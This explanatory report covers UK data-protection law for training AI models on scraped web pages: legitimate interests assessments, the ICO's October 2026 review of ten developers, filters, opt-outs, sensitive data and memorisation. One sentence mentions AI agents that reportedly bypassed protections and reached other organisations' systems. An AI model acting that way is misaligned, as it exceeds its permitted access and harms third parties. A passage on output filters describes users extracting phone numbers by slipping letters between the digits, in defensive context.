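> We want to pre-train a text model and sell access to it through our own website. It will help people in the UK to write letters, summarise documents and answer everyday practical questions in English. We will not offer it as a way to look up private individuals, and our terms of use will forbid this. We assess training on customers' conversations separately. To test whether we need scraped pages, we trained three small models on equal amounts of text. The model trained on licensed text alone answered 52% of our practical questions correctly. Adding synthetic text raised this to 55%, and adding a sample of scraped pages instead raised it to 71%. All three models were equally good at summarising documents. We will therefore license formal text, and scrape only advice sites and forums from a list we have reviewed.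 The model has to learn how people write about one another, so we will keep names in ordinary sentences. Replacing every name reduced correct answers about public figures from 80% to 61%. The model does not need anyone's contact details, so we will remove phone numbers, email addresses and home addresses before training. Removing them made no measurable difference to our small models. We will not scrape people directories, sports results or family notices.

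| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| A product with particular tasks and users replaces "advance AI technology" | A reviewer can now ask whether a given type of page helps with those tasks |
| Sales replace "the benefit of society" | A commercial interest is legitimate, and Pellworth has no evidence of a wider benefit |
| Pellworth excludes one use and assesses customers' conversations separately | The exclusion limits what customers may do with the model, and the conversations raise different questions of necessity |
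| Test results replace "only the web can supply" | The ICO expects evidence that other methods are unsuitable |
| The sentence about other developers has gone | Standard practice does not prove necessity |
| A reviewed list of advice sites and forums replaces the whole web | The tests showed a benefit only for practical questions |
| Pellworth decides which types of personal data to keep, instead of calling them all incidental | The law applies to incidental processing too, and some types are easier to justify than others |

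The new version is much better, but the ICO could still criticise it. Pellworth doesn't explain why it couldn't license text from the forums themselves. Its last test shows that the names of public figures are useful, which is a poor reason to keep the names of private individuals, and Pellworth hasn't tried replacing only the private names. Pellworth also had to scrape a sample of pages to run the tests. The sample contained personal data, so the company should have completed a smaller LIA before collecting it.

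## How must a developer weigh its interests against people's rights?

Even if Pellworth convinces the ICO that it needs forum threads to train its chatbot, it still has to pass the balancing test for the people in those threads.

A developer seems to start in a weak position that it has to strengthen. In 2024 the ICO called scraping for generative AI high-risk, invisible processing. The legal guide Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) concludes from this that training on personal data is unlikely to pass the test, which probably goes too far. The ICO still accepts that developers can rely on legitimate interests, and in October 2026 it asked ten of them for improvements, not for a halt to training. HCR Law summarises what the ICO wants here as "technical safeguards and innovative transparency mechanisms".

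### What goes into the balance

The developer's interest is the one it identified in the purpose test, usually selling a product. The weight of that interest depends on what the developer would lose by leaving the data out. A chatbot might be much worse without any forum posts, but the developer loses almost nothing by leaving out phone numbers, so even a small risk to people is enough reason to remove the numbers.

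On the other side, the nature of the data matters. Someone's home address and the details of their debts or divorce aren't special category data in law, but they can do far more damage than a finishing time in a fun run can.

The source of the data also affects the balance. A council publishes a councillor's statement so that people will read it. Someone who posts on a forum about a bailiff's visit is writing for a few dozen people in the same trouble, even though a crawler can reach the post just as easily. Some personal data is online only because somebody else leaked it or set up a website carelessly.

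A reasonable person's expectations may be changing, since someone who posts on a forum in 2026 has probably heard that AI companies scrape the web. But people can be vaguely aware of scraping without expecting a particular company to copy a particular post. It would also be odd if developers could weaken people's rights by scraping so much that everyone came to expect it.

A developer that scrapes data has no direct relationship with the people in it, as EM Law also notes. This weakens its case because those people have had no reason to expect the training and the developer has no easy way to tell them about it. A company that trains on its own users' conversations is in a better position on both points because it can show users a notice on screen. However, those conversations also mention colleagues and relatives who have no relationship with the company.

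Children's interests carry extra weight under Article 6(1)(f). A child is less likely to understand what a company might do with a post, and parents, schools and sports clubs put a lot of children's data online without asking the children. A developer can exclude school websites and games forums for young players, but it can't reliably pick out a 13-year-old's comment on a general forum because a scraped page rarely gives its author's age.

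The developer then has to consider how likely harm is and how bad it would be. The ICO is worried that people can extract passwords, email signatures and API keys (codes that give a program access to an online service) from a model, according to Poireault. An attacker could use the keys to break into a system and find more information there. A model can also reveal an address to someone who shouldn't have it, or make a false statement about a person by mixing up two people with the same name.

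Even if the risk to any one person is tiny, as a developer might argue, a large dataset could still lead to serious harm for many people. In a hypothetical example, if the dataset covered ten million people and the average chance of serious harm were one in 100,000, about 100 people would suffer it. Some people also face a much higher risk than the average, such as a woman who has moved house to get away from a violent ex-partner and whose new address appears in a parish newsletter.

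The same crawl can collect pages for which the balance is very different:

| Scraped page | In favour of using it | Against using it |
|---|---|---|
| A councillor's statement on a council website | The councillor wrote it for the public, about a public role | Very little, unless it includes a home address |
| The fun run results | The data is not very sensitive | The runners wouldn't expect it, some may be children, and a list of names teaches a model little |
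| The landlord thread | It is a good example of informal English | The tenant wrote it for other tenants, and the landlord might recognise them |
| A 13-year-old's post about a row with a friend | It is also informal English | The author is a child and may regret the post as an adult |
| A help forum post with a password in it | The rest of the post may be useful | The password could let an attacker into an account |

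A developer can assess pages by type, since it can't assess billions of them one by one. If its legitimate interests assessment treated all "publicly available data" as a single type, the developer would have to justify using a password and a councillor's statement with the same argument.

### Why people need to know

The ICO says that generative AI involves personal data "often processed invisibly and across a complex supply chain", and that it poses risks particularly when people are unaware of the processing. A person who doesn't know that a developer has their data can't object to its use, ask for a copy or point out a mistake. If nearly everyone in a dataset doesn't know, the developer can hardly claim in its LIA that the right to object protects them.

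Under the UK GDPR, a controller that obtains personal data from someone other than the person concerned must tell that person, normally within a month. The controller is exempt if telling people individually would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and a developer that scrapes the web can often make a good case for this exemption. But it must then protect people in other ways, including by publishing the information it would have given them.

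A developer that keeps its use of personal data secret can lose its lawful basis as well as breach the separate duty to inform people. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reads the ICO's 2024 position to mean that processing may become unlawful if a developer can't tell people how it has used their personal data.

A better privacy notice can help people who never read it, because journalists, researchers, campaigners and the owners of scraped websites do read such notices and can tell others. If a notice is specific enough for a forum moderator to discover that a developer has copied the forum, the moderator can warn thousands of members. There is still some truth in the objection that a better notice wouldn't change much because hardly anyone reads them, particularly for people who have no reason to visit the developer's website.

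### What to tell people who never used the product

In Poireault's summary, the ICO demanded "meaningful transparency" in October. Its earlier statements give a better idea of what this involves. In its December 2024 blog post, the ICO suggested "accessible and specific information". It also wants companies that train on users' data to use plain language, according to RPC's *ICO Statement on Generative AI Model Training*.

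Both of the following notices are invented. A typical vague one might read:

> We may use publicly available information from the internet to develop and improve our services.

A reader can't tell from this whether the company has anything about them, or what to do if it has. A more useful notice would read:

> Between March and June 2026 we copied pages from 41,000 websites to train a text model. Most are advice sites, forums and news sites, and you can search the full list here. The pages include names, usernames and people's descriptions of their own lives. We remove email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses before training, but we know from tests that we miss some. To object, you can send us the address of the page without creating an account, and we will leave the page out of the next model, which we plan to start training in November.

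The second notice is written for people who have never used the product. It gives the dates, sources and types of data they need to work out whether they are affected. It also states that the filter is imperfect and sets a deadline for objecting, because an objection is more useful before training begins.

Developers have some reason to resist publishing a full list of sites, because it could help competitors and might attract copyright claims. A developer could instead let people enter a web address and see whether the crawl included it, which would answer most people's questions. A search by name would be easier to use but much more dangerous, because anyone could type in a neighbour's name and find out where that person's details appear.

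Under the ICO's 2024 position, organisations should also demonstrate how their transparency measures work, according to Skadden's *ICO Publishes Outcomes of GenAI Consultation* (2025), so publishing a notice isn't enough. A developer could test its notice by asking 200 people who have never used its chatbot to find out whether a particular forum was in the training data and how to object, then recording how many succeeded and how long they took. If only 30 succeeded, the developer would know that its notice doesn't work.

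### Safeguards that "materially reduce risk"

Safeguards can help a developer pass a balancing test it would otherwise fail, but they count only to the extent that they reduce the effect on people. Developers have to show that their safeguards "materially reduce risk", in Poireault's wording. This seems to mean that the reduction must be large enough to matter to the people concerned, and that the developer must have evidence of it. To provide that evidence, the developer needs to know what the risk would be without the safeguard.

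The ICO has also warned that it will intervene if organisations "expose people to avoidable harm or proceed without adequate safeguards". A developer that knows of a cheap, effective safeguard and doesn't use it has reason to worry, because any harm the safeguard would have prevented could count as avoidable.

The safeguards that developers use work at different stages, and they fail in different ways.

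**Source exclusions** stop a crawler from visiting certain sites. The developer gives the crawler a list of web addresses, or address patterns, to skip. This is the most protective measure for the pages it covers, because the developer never collects them. But the list may include a people directory and miss a dozen smaller sites that republish its entries, and a developer that buys a ready-made crawl gets whatever the seller collected. An exclusion list also does nothing about personal data on ordinary sites. Jameson notes that EU regulators accept that a controller can't always tell beforehand whether scraping will capture sensitive data, even with filters. A developer should therefore check afterwards. It could search the crawl for addresses it meant to exclude, and for distinctive sentences from the excluded sites, which would reveal copies.

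**Removing identifiers** happens after collection. Simple software looks for fixed patterns, such as the "@" in an email address or the 11 digits of most British phone numbers. For names and postal addresses, developers generally use a small model that has learned to recognise them from context. The software then deletes the identifier or replaces it with a label or an invented identifier. It will miss a phone number written out in words, and a model trained on American text may be bad at recognising Welsh place names. Even if the software removes every identifier it looks for, a person may still be recognisable from the rest of the page, as with the tenant and the dog. A developer can test the software by having people mark the personal data on a random sample of pages and counting how much of it the software finds. The developer should also ask testers to try to identify people from the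 filtered pages.

**Deduplication** removes repeated text. Software can find exact copies by computing a short code from each page and comparing the codes, and near-copies by measuring how many short runs of words two pages share. Deduplication helps privacy because a model is much more likely to memorise a passage that appears hundreds of times in its training data than one that appears once. But it normally keeps one copy, so the personal data is still there, and a model can sometimes memorise a passage that appears only once.

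Deduplication can miss repeated text such as the email signatures that concern the ICO. Someone who has posted 500 messages to a public mailing list may have ended each one with the same signature and phone number. Because the messages differ, software that compares whole pages will keep all 500. Software that compares passages could catch the signature if the developer has set it to look for passages that short. To test this, a developer could add invented signatures to a small model's training data, some once and some 500 times, and check how often it can extract them from the model with and without deduplication.

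**Output filters** check a finished model's output before the user sees it. A filter might block anything that looks like a home address, or any long passage that matches the training data. It can protect people when everything else has failed, and a developer can improve it without retraining the model. However, a filter for exact matches will miss a paraphrase or translation, and a user may get round it by asking for a phone number with a letter between the digits. A filter can also block harmless answers, such as a plumber's business number. The best evidence of how well a filter works comes from skilled testers trying to extract personal data with it on and off, including testers who already know something about the person, as an ex-partner would.

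An output filter offers little protection if people can download the model, because they can run it without the filter. A developer also can't assume that its customers are responsible for the outputs. Osborne Clarke reports that the ICO thinks developers are unlikely to be processors (organisations that handle data on another's behalf) when others deploy systems based on their models, because their training choices so strongly influence what happens later.

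The developer has to test these safeguards together because their errors may not be independent. Two filters that miss 5% and 10% of addresses would together miss only 0.5% if their errors were independent. But an address in an unusual format may well get past both filters for the same reason, especially if they use the same patterns, so the actual share could be higher.

### How much a 95% filter leaves behind

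Suppose a developer collects 10 billion web pages, 2% of them contain personal data, and a filter catches 95% of those. These figures are invented, and the real share of pages with personal data is probably much higher.

10 billion × 2% = 200 million pages with personal data

200 million × 5% = 10 million pages that the filter misses

If a developer writes in its LIA only that it "filters out personal data", the reader can't tell whether the filter leaves behind 2 million pages (if it catches 99%), 10 million (95%) or 100 million (50%). The balancing test depends on what remains, so the LIA has to give the filter's performance.

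Even "95%" could mean 95% of pages or 95% of the separate pieces of personal data. If each of the 200 million pages contains five pieces, and the filter has a 95% chance of catching each one regardless of the others, its chance of catching all five on a page is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. About 45 million pages would still contain at least one piece of personal data.

The developer also has to measure the rate on a large random sample of all the pages. Checking only the pages the filter removed would show how often it removed pages wrongly, but not how many pages with personal data it missed. A sample of 1,000 pages would contain about 20 with personal data. If the filter caught 19 of those, the measured rate would be 95%, but with so few pages the true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%, which would leave 50 million pages with personal data unfiltered. A sample of 100,000 would contain about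 2,000 pages with personal data and would narrow the range to roughly 94% to 96%.

The developer needs a rate for its own crawl, because a filter that does well on tidy business emails may do badly on forum slang. A rate that researchers measured on someone else's data is not a good substitute.

A filter strict enough to remove anything remotely suspicious would also remove some pages without personal data. If it wrongly removed 1% of the 9.8 billion such pages, the developer would lose 98 million harmless pages. Keeping them is a genuine interest that the developer should weigh, and the LIA should give this figure too.

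A weak LIA might contain this sentence:

> We use industry-standard filters to remove personal data.

With the results of an invented test, it could instead read:

> We took 100,000 pages at random from the crawl and had two people check each one. They found personal data on 2,000 pages, and our filter caught 1,900 of these. Of the 100 pages it missed, 61 contained only names in ordinary sentences, 27 contained postal addresses and 12 contained phone numbers written in words.

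The last sentence is the most useful for the balancing test. If 27 of every 100 missed pages contain a postal address, so do 2.7 million of the 10 million missed pages left in the full crawl. Names in ordinary sentences may be tolerable, but it is hard to see how a developer could justify leaving in so many addresses without first trying a better address filter.

### Objecting and opting out

A person who uses the right to object must give reasons relating to their own situation, such as a stalker looking for them. The developer must then prove that it has compelling grounds to continue, or that it needs the data for legal claims. It must also tell people about the right clearly and separately from other information.

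In an ordinary case, a developer seems unlikely to have compelling grounds for refusing an objection. A model trained on billions of pages would be just as good without one person's forum posts. The expense of finding the posts might make it difficult to comply, but it doesn't show that the developer needs them. Nor would it help to argue that the model would suffer if everybody objected, because the developer has to decide on the objection it has actually received.

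The law already requires developers to honour valid objections, so promising to do so adds little to the balance. An opt-out is simpler because people can refuse without giving reasons. An unconditional opt-out also goes further than the law requires, which makes it a better safeguard. RPC reports that when the ICO considered how companies train on users' data, it wanted them to make objecting simpler and provide clear opt-outs.

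An opt-out's effect depends on when the person uses it. Before collection, it can keep the data out altogether. A website's owner can use a file to tell crawlers to stay away, and well-behaved crawlers will follow the instruction. But a person whose name appears on somebody else's site has no control over whether the owner does this.

Between collection and training, the developer can still delete a person's data from its dataset if it can find it. A name is rarely enough because hundreds of people may share it. Some developers have argued that they needn't respond to requests from people they can no longer identify in the training data. The ICO has cautioned against relying on this exception too broadly, according to Stevens & Bolton. SCL explains that a developer that uses it must demonstrate that it can't identify the person, and must let them provide more information that would make identification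 possible. For example, a person could send the web address of a forum thread and prove that the username is theirs, which would make their data fairly easy to find.

After training, deleting the page keeps it out of the next model but doesn't change the existing one. The developer could block the person's name with an output filter, which would prevent some harm but also block answers about everyone else with that name.

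Users of a chatbot face the same limit. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) let people on its Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether the company could use their data to improve its models, with a five-year retention period for those who take part. Users can change the setting at any time. Someone who switches it off after a year can prevent later training on their conversations, but this doesn't change a model that has already been trained on them. The setting also gives no control to other people mentioned in those conversations, such as a colleague whose drinking the user asked about.

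Opt-outs are also difficult to maintain for scraped data, because a developer that deletes everything it holds about a person may collect the same pages again in its next crawl. To prevent this, it has to keep a list of people who have opted out, with enough detail to recognise them, and that list is itself personal data. The developer can reduce the risk by storing web addresses instead of names where possible and using the list only to honour opt-outs.

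Evidence that an opt-out works could include the number of requests, how many the developer refused and why, and whether the pages reappeared in the next dataset. The developer could also test the opt-out by publishing some pages, letting its crawler collect them, and then sending in an objection. A small number of requests proves very little, because people may be content with the training or unaware of it.

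## What gaps did the ICO find, and what did the ten developers agree to change?

According to DIGIT, the ten developers provided or promised clearer information about how they use people's data, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. Coverage of the ICO's report links specific changes to only two companies, Anthropic and Apple. Both changes concern how the company explains its use of data, and neither reduces how much it collects.

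The coverage gives no count of the faults the ICO found in the developers' legitimate interests assessments (LIAs), so the best evidence about them is indirect. The ICO criticised the industry as a whole in 2024, and some of the 2026 changes imply that something was missing before. Neither is conclusive, because the 2024 criticism may not apply to Cohere, for example, and a company can improve a document that was already good enough.

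### Faults the ICO has described

The ICO's 2024 criticisms came from a consultation in which anyone could submit arguments. The ICO was not yet reviewing particular companies' LIAs.

On the purpose test, developers responding to the ICO's consultation made many broad claims about innovation and benefits to society. Their LIAs may have been more precise than these public responses.

On necessity, law firm Slaughter and May's article *ICO Gen AI consultation response* describes the ICO's position on scraping as "more robust" after the consultation, when the regulator began to expect evidence that other data sources were unsuitable. This new expectation suggests that developers had mostly asserted their need for scraped data without demonstrating it, although that is an inference.

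Two of the criticisms affect the balancing test. The first is the lack of transparency, which Stephen Almond, writing as the ICO's executive director of regulatory risk, called serious in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (2024). A&O Shearman's *ICO publish outcome report on AI consultation series* reports the second, the ICO's concern that organisations developing and using generative AI don't let people exercise their rights effectively, particularly over scraped data. A company can usually find a customer's data through the customer's account, but a tenant who complained about a landlord on a forum has no account with the developer that scraped the thread.

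Slaughter and May report that the ICO received minimal evidence that developers could mitigate the privacy risks of scraping. That is a serious gap for anyone relying on legitimate interests, but it doesn't prove that the evidence didn't exist. Developers may have preferred not to share their test results in a consultation, especially if the results were bad.

The table separates what the ICO stated about the industry from what the later changes imply about individual companies.

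| Part of the LIA | Stated by the ICO in 2024, about the industry | Implied by the changes of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No estimate of how many LIAs were vague | Apple's LIA lacked detail on its purposes for training data, and Anthropic's public policy may not have separated its purposes clearly |
| Necessity | Developers must show why other sources of data are unsuitable | Nothing specific |
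| Balancing | A serious lack of transparency, and poor handling of people's rights | Some developers' notices and rights procedures needed improvement |
| Safeguards | Minimal evidence that developers could mitigate the risks of scraping | Apple's LIA lacked detail on its safety measures and filters, and some developers' assessments of safeguards were not demanding enough |

The necessity row has the most surprising gap. The ICO had toughened its position on necessity more than on the other tests, yet neither of the two documented changes requires a company to show that it needed to scrape. The ICO may have been satisfied with the developers' reasons, or the coverage may have left out its criticisms.

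It is also hard to say how common any of these faults was, because "serious" and "minimal" describe an impression, not a number of companies. The technology sector sent only eight responses on scraping, so the ten developers probably did not each send one.

The October figure of ten out of ten is more precise, but it counts companies that changed or promised to change anything. It suggests that the ICO found room for improvement at each company, though not necessarily in its LIA. One may have needed a better notice and another a better way to object. The coverage links only Apple's LIA to a change, so anywhere from one to ten of the LIAs could have had gaps.

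The ICO made one general criticism in October. In a statement quoted by Privacy Laws & Business, it acknowledged that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance with data protection law and with data protection by design, the duty to build protections into a system from the start. The wording is mild, and difficulty complying is not the same as breaking the law. But the criticism is about how developers train models, so a better LIA alone would not solve the problem.

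### What Apple's promise implies

Apple's promise to add details about its purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters covers its privacy documentation as well as its LIA.

Privacy Laws & Business doesn't quote any ICO criticism of Apple, so the gap is inferred from Apple's promise. That inference is fairly safe, because a company has no reason to promise details that its LIA already contains. The size of the gap is much less certain. The LIA could have omitted Apple's filters altogether, or mentioned them briefly without explaining what they exclude.

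The missing detail about purposes is probably the more serious problem, because without it a reviewer can't apply the necessity test properly.

The promise about filters is different because it refers to filters Apple already seems to have. If so, the ICO found a fault in Apple's description of its safeguards, and Apple may not need to change the filters themselves. An LIA that omits a working filter makes the company's case look weaker than it is. Such an omission could easily happen if lawyers wrote the LIA and engineers ran the filters. The details might also have been in another document, such as a data protection impact assessment.

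Adding the details could still be uncomfortable for a company. "Exclusion filters" might mean a list of sites that a crawler never visits, or software that discards pages after the crawler has copied them. If the company explained the difference in its LIA, it would reveal how much personal data it collects and then discards, and a reviewer would ask why the crawler had visited those sites.

The level of detail matters too. Both of these sentences, which are invented, would add information about a filter:

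> We apply exclusion filters to our training data to protect privacy.

> Our crawler skips 8,200 people directories, school websites and court listings. We review the list every three months, and in our last check we found copies of 140 excluded pages on other sites.

The first would arguably meet a commitment to "include details", but it would barely help anyone carrying out the balancing test. With the second, a reviewer could ask why those types of site are on the list, whether the company removed the 140 copies, and whether three months is too long to wait.

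The coverage doesn't include a deadline for Apple or indicate whether the company will reconsider its conclusion after adding the details. An LIA is supposed to lead to a decision, so Apple should weigh the risk again if the new information shows that a filter misses a lot of home addresses.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic has already updated its policy for non-users to explain its distinct purposes. As with Apple, the gap is inferred from the change, but the inference is less certain here. The old policy may have combined several purposes, it may have been adequate but less clear than the ICO wanted, or Anthropic may have had new processing to describe. The coverage doesn't say that Anthropic broke the law.

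The change should help people whose data a crawler has copied. Suppose the woman who moved to escape her ex-partner finds the parish newsletter with her new address in it. If a developer's policy mentions only "developing our models", she can't tell what she would be objecting to. If the policy lists training and safety testing separately, she can object to training on the newsletter but accept a brief test of whether the model gives out her address, though she may well prefer to object to both.

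She still might not learn whether the developer has the newsletter. A list of purposes explains why a company uses data, but people would need information about the company's sources to find out whether their own data is involved. The coverage doesn't mention a change to what Anthropic discloses about its sources.

It also doesn't mention Anthropic's LIA. The company may have had to revise it, because each purpose has to pass the three tests and a policy with several purposes would be inconsistent with an LIA that assessed only one. Or the LIA may already have separated the purposes, and Anthropic may have just copied the distinction into its public policy. The ICO's intervention would have improved the company's legal reasoning if the LIA was revised, but only what the public can see of that reasoning if it wasn't.

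Outsiders can check at least part of Anthropic's change by comparing the current policy with an archived copy. They can't do the same for Apple's LIA unless Apple publishes it, though they can look for changes in Apple's public privacy documentation. These documents wouldn't show whether either company handles anyone's data differently.

### The ten developers compared

| Developer | Change described in the coverage | Made or promised | What it concerns | Gap |
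|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its policy for non-users explains its distinct purposes | Made | Public information | Inferred: purposes not clearly separated |
| Apple | Its LIA and privacy documentation will cover purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters | Promised, with no date given | LIA and other privacy documentation | Inferred: too little detail on all three |
| Amazon | None specified | Unclear | Unclear | None named |
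| Cohere | None specified | Unclear | Unclear | None named |
| DeepSeek | None specified | Unclear | Unclear | None named |
| Google | None specified | Unclear | Unclear | None named |
| Meta | None specified | Unclear | Unclear | None named |
| Microsoft | None specified | Unclear | Unclear | None named |
| OpenAI | None specified | Unclear | Unclear | None named |
| Stability AI | None specified | Unclear | Unclear | None named |

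Privacy Laws & Business presents Anthropic and Apple as examples, so the short entries for the other eight developers reflect its coverage and don't mean that those companies did less. The article begins by saying that the ten developers have made changes or committed to make them. It also lists the eight as companies that "have made changes", but that phrase alone doesn't establish that all eight have finished.

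Some of these companies have also dealt with the ICO on matters separate from the October changes. In January 2026, the ICO reported changes at Microsoft and Meta that may be unrelated to an LIA for training data. The ICO has also made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about AI agents that reportedly bypassed protections and reached other organisations' systems. Those enquiries concern the testing and use of agents, so the three companies' commitments on training data don't resolve them.

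Even if all eight had made the same promise, its effect would depend on the company. A better filter for phone numbers and email addresses could help with a text model but would do little for people in the photographs that Stability AI might use to train an image generator. To protect them, a developer might exclude certain sites or blur faces, and would then have to consider whether the model still worked.

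DeepSeek's models can run outside its own service, so a promise to block home addresses in its chatbot's answers would protect people only from users of that chatbot. A promise to remove addresses before training would protect people more because it would affect every copy of the next model.

Cohere sells mainly to businesses, so few of the people in its training data are likely to have heard of it. A clearer notice on its website would have fewer readers than the same notice from Google.

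### What "tougher assessments" might mean

The third kind of change is most closely connected with LIAs, and the coverage describes it slightly differently. Poireault writes of companies "conducting tougher assessments of safeguards", meaning that the developers examine their own measures. Stan writes of "tougher checks on developers' safeguards", which could mean checks by someone else. DIGIT's wording is closer to Poireault's, and self-assessment is the more likely meaning because the companies themselves made or promised these changes.

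A developer could make an assessment tougher just by measuring what its filters miss. It could go further and set a limit in advance, such as no more than one home address per 10,000 pages, and refuse to train until the data met it.

A developer that only measures may do nothing about a bad result, but one that has to meet a limit before training must act on it. Without knowing which kind of assessment the companies promised, we can't tell whether the data used to train their next models will be any different.

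Developers might also make their assessments longer without making them tougher. Suppose a developer's old LIA had one paragraph on its filter, and the new one has 12 pages on the software, the staff who maintain it and their meetings about it. The new assessment is no tougher if the developer never counts the addresses that get through the filter.

### Which changes affect the data itself?

One way to compare the changes is by the immediate effect each would have if a company made no others. A change might shrink the dataset, alter how the model behaves, or let people do something they couldn't do before. If it does none of these, it changes only how the company describes its use of data.

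| Possible change | What would be different | Effect on the data itself |
|---|---|---|
| A public policy separates the company's purposes | People understand the training better | None directly |
| An LIA describes filters that already exist | A reviewer can judge the company's reasoning | None directly |
| A company measures what its filter misses | It knows how much personal data remains | None unless it acts on the result |
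| An objection form is easier to complete | More people can object | Some, if the company then removes their data |
| A filter blocks a person's details in a chatbot's answers | Users are less likely to see them | None: the model itself is unchanged |
| A crawler skips more sites | The company no longer copies those pages | Less data from the next crawl |
| A company stops using a dataset for training | Later models don't learn from it | Substantial, for as long as it stops |

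By this standard, Anthropic's change and Apple's promise alter descriptions. The other eight companies' changes could belong in any row.

Changes to people's rights are the hardest to classify, because a developer could announce a "stronger mechanism" whether the change affects many people's data or almost none. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people try to object in a year. The developer's old form required them to prove that its chatbot had given out their details, and only 100 managed it. The new form asks for a web page's address instead, and 700 succeed. If the developer removes the pages for 650 of them, the new form has changed how it handles many people's data. If it sends all 700 a polite reply but leaves the pages in the dataset, the new form has had almost no effect.

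The output filter in the table is another change that can look bigger than it is. Some respondents to the 2024 consultation offered measures that did not fully address the ICO's concerns about people's rights, and A&O Shearman note that the ICO did not accept output filters as equivalent to deleting data from a model. Adding a filter in response to an erasure request is useful, but the person who made the request may wrongly think the company has deleted their data from the model.

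Changes to documents can still lead to changes in practice. When the imaginary company Pellworth rewrote its statement of purpose, it had to decide which sites it needed, and it dropped people directories and sports results. Apple could similarly find that some of its data serves none of the purposes it writes down. A clear public policy also makes it easier for a journalist or a former employee to point out that a company isn't following it.

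But a company can describe its current practice more fully, conclude that the practice is justified, and carry on as before. The coverage contains no example of any of the ten developers dropping a source or tightening a filter because of what it wrote in its LIA, which would be evidence that the improved LIA had made a difference.

Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said the commitments would help people "better understand and control how their data is used". What Anthropic has done and part of what Apple has promised fit the claim about understanding, but control depends on the stronger rights mechanisms, and the coverage doesn't name the companies that introduced them or explain how they work.

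The ICO has obtained larger practical changes before, including the halts to data processing it reported in January 2026. While it lasts, a halt protects even people who have never heard of the company or read its privacy policy. Neither of the two changes described in October does that, though one of the other eight companies may have agreed to a change that comes closer.

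## What about sensitive data, and personal data that stays in the trained model?

Even a flawless legitimate interests assessment (LIA) leaves two legal problems unresolved. First, an LIA addresses the lawful basis under Article 6, but special category data also needs a condition under Article 9, and legitimate interests isn't one. Second, a trained model may itself contain personal data, in which case people's rights apply to the model as well as to the dataset.

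DIGIT reports that the ICO took a position on both subjects in October 2026, but doesn't describe either position. The best guides to them are the law and the ICO's other statements.

### Why sensitive data needs a second justification

Article 9 of the UK GDPR prohibits the use of special category data unless one of ten conditions applies. Special category data covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation. It also covers data "revealing" racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. For example, a parish newsletter that thanks someone for leading the prayers reveals their religion without stating it.

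A page about a sensitive subject isn't necessarily special category data. An identifiable patient's diary of living with diabetes is health data, but a list of the symptoms of diabetes isn't about anyone in particular, so data protection law doesn't restrict a developer's use of it.

A broad crawl will collect many such diaries. Pellworth, the imaginary company, chose to scrape advice sites and forums because they made its chatbot better at answering practical questions. But someone who asks a forum how to appeal after being refused disability benefit will usually describe the disability, so some of the most useful pages for Pellworth contain a lot of health data.

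Pellworth can't solve this by showing that the benefits of training outweigh the risks to the people who wrote the posts. That argument is part of the balancing test, and Pellworth would still need to meet a condition under Article 9.

The ICO did not specifically consider special category data in its 2024 consultation, according to A&O Shearman, though it was already scrutinising generative AI developers' use of such data.

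### Does any Article 9 condition fit?

Jameson, a data protection lawyer, calls special category data "a known problem without a solution" because no condition in the EU's version of Article 9 applies neatly or generally to model development. The UK's conditions are very similar, and some of their detail is in the Data Protection Act 2018.

Explicit consent requires people to state clearly that they agree to the use of their sensitive data. Getting it for scraped pages is as impractical as getting ordinary consent.

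The condition for data that a person has "manifestly made public" looks much better suited to scraping, but it applies only if the person published the information themselves. It would probably cover an MP's announcement on her own website that she has cancer. Much of the sensitive information online comes instead from relatives, journalists, employers and parish newsletters, and a crawler can't reliably distinguish it from what people have published about themselves.

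It is also unclear how public a post has to be. A man who describes his HIV treatment on a forum may know that strangers can read it, but he chose the forum because its members also have HIV. If he used a pseudonym and someone else later linked it to his name, he didn't make that link public. A developer that relied on this condition would need to consider who wrote each page and what they intended, which it can't do for billions of pages.

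Research is the most interesting candidate because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines scientific research broadly. Commercial work, privately funded work and technological development can all qualify if they can reasonably be described as scientific. A developer could therefore argue that training a new kind of model is research.

However, the Article 9 condition for research also requires the processing to be necessary for the research and in the public interest, with safeguards for the people concerned. A university that trains a model on patients' posts to study how people describe pain has a reasonable case. A company training the next version of a subscription chatbot would find that case much harder to make, even if its engineers publish some of their methods.

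Another condition covers monitoring equality of opportunity. It might allow a developer to test whether a model treats people of different ethnic origins equally, but that requires a small test dataset and wouldn't justify training on data from the web.

A developer may therefore have a condition for some of the sensitive pages in its crawl but not for others, and it won't know which. EU regulators have proposed a limited exception for incidental collection, but their draft guidance doesn't bind the ICO.

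### What developers can do in the meantime

According to DIGIT, the ICO's position covers how developers can use special category data lawfully, which suggests that the ICO thinks at least some uses are lawful. The coverage doesn't specify which condition for using this data the ICO would accept. The general requirements that Poireault lists still apply, including meaningful transparency and safeguards that materially reduce risk. Developers can meet these requirements in several ways, but none of them removes the need for a valid condition.

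It can keep its crawler away from sites where most pages are sensitive, such as patient forums, dating sites and support groups for people leaving a religion. It can also filter what it collects, but sensitive data is harder to find than phone numbers because it has no fixed format. "Depression" can mean an illness, a weather system or an economic slump, and "She's been off the drink since March" reveals a health problem without medical terms.

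Filtering too much also has drawbacks. If a developer removed every page in which someone mentions being gay, its model would learn about gay people mostly from what others write about them, and would probably give worse answers to gay users. It might be better to keep such pages but remove the details that identify the writer, although software will make mistakes at that too.

For the sensitive data that remains, the developer should record which condition it relies on, for which pages, and where the condition fits badly. It should also decide in advance what to do when someone finds sensitive data in the dataset. A developer might plausibly say it didn't know that a crawl included details of a man's HIV treatment, but not after he has complained about it.

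### How a model memorises its training data

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. During training, software gives the model pieces of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights to make the right answer more likely. Most of what the model learns is general. After training on many complaints about landlords, for example, it will predict that "boiler" is likely to follow "he refused to fix the".

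But no general pattern can predict a particular person's phone number. If an email signature containing the number appears 500 times in the training data, the small adjustments add up until the model can produce the number in full, which is called memorisation. The weights then contain enough information to reproduce the number, even though nobody could find it written in the model's file.

Larger models tend to memorise more, but a correct answer doesn't prove memorisation. For example, a model's output that a vicar's husband is a Christian may just be a guess.

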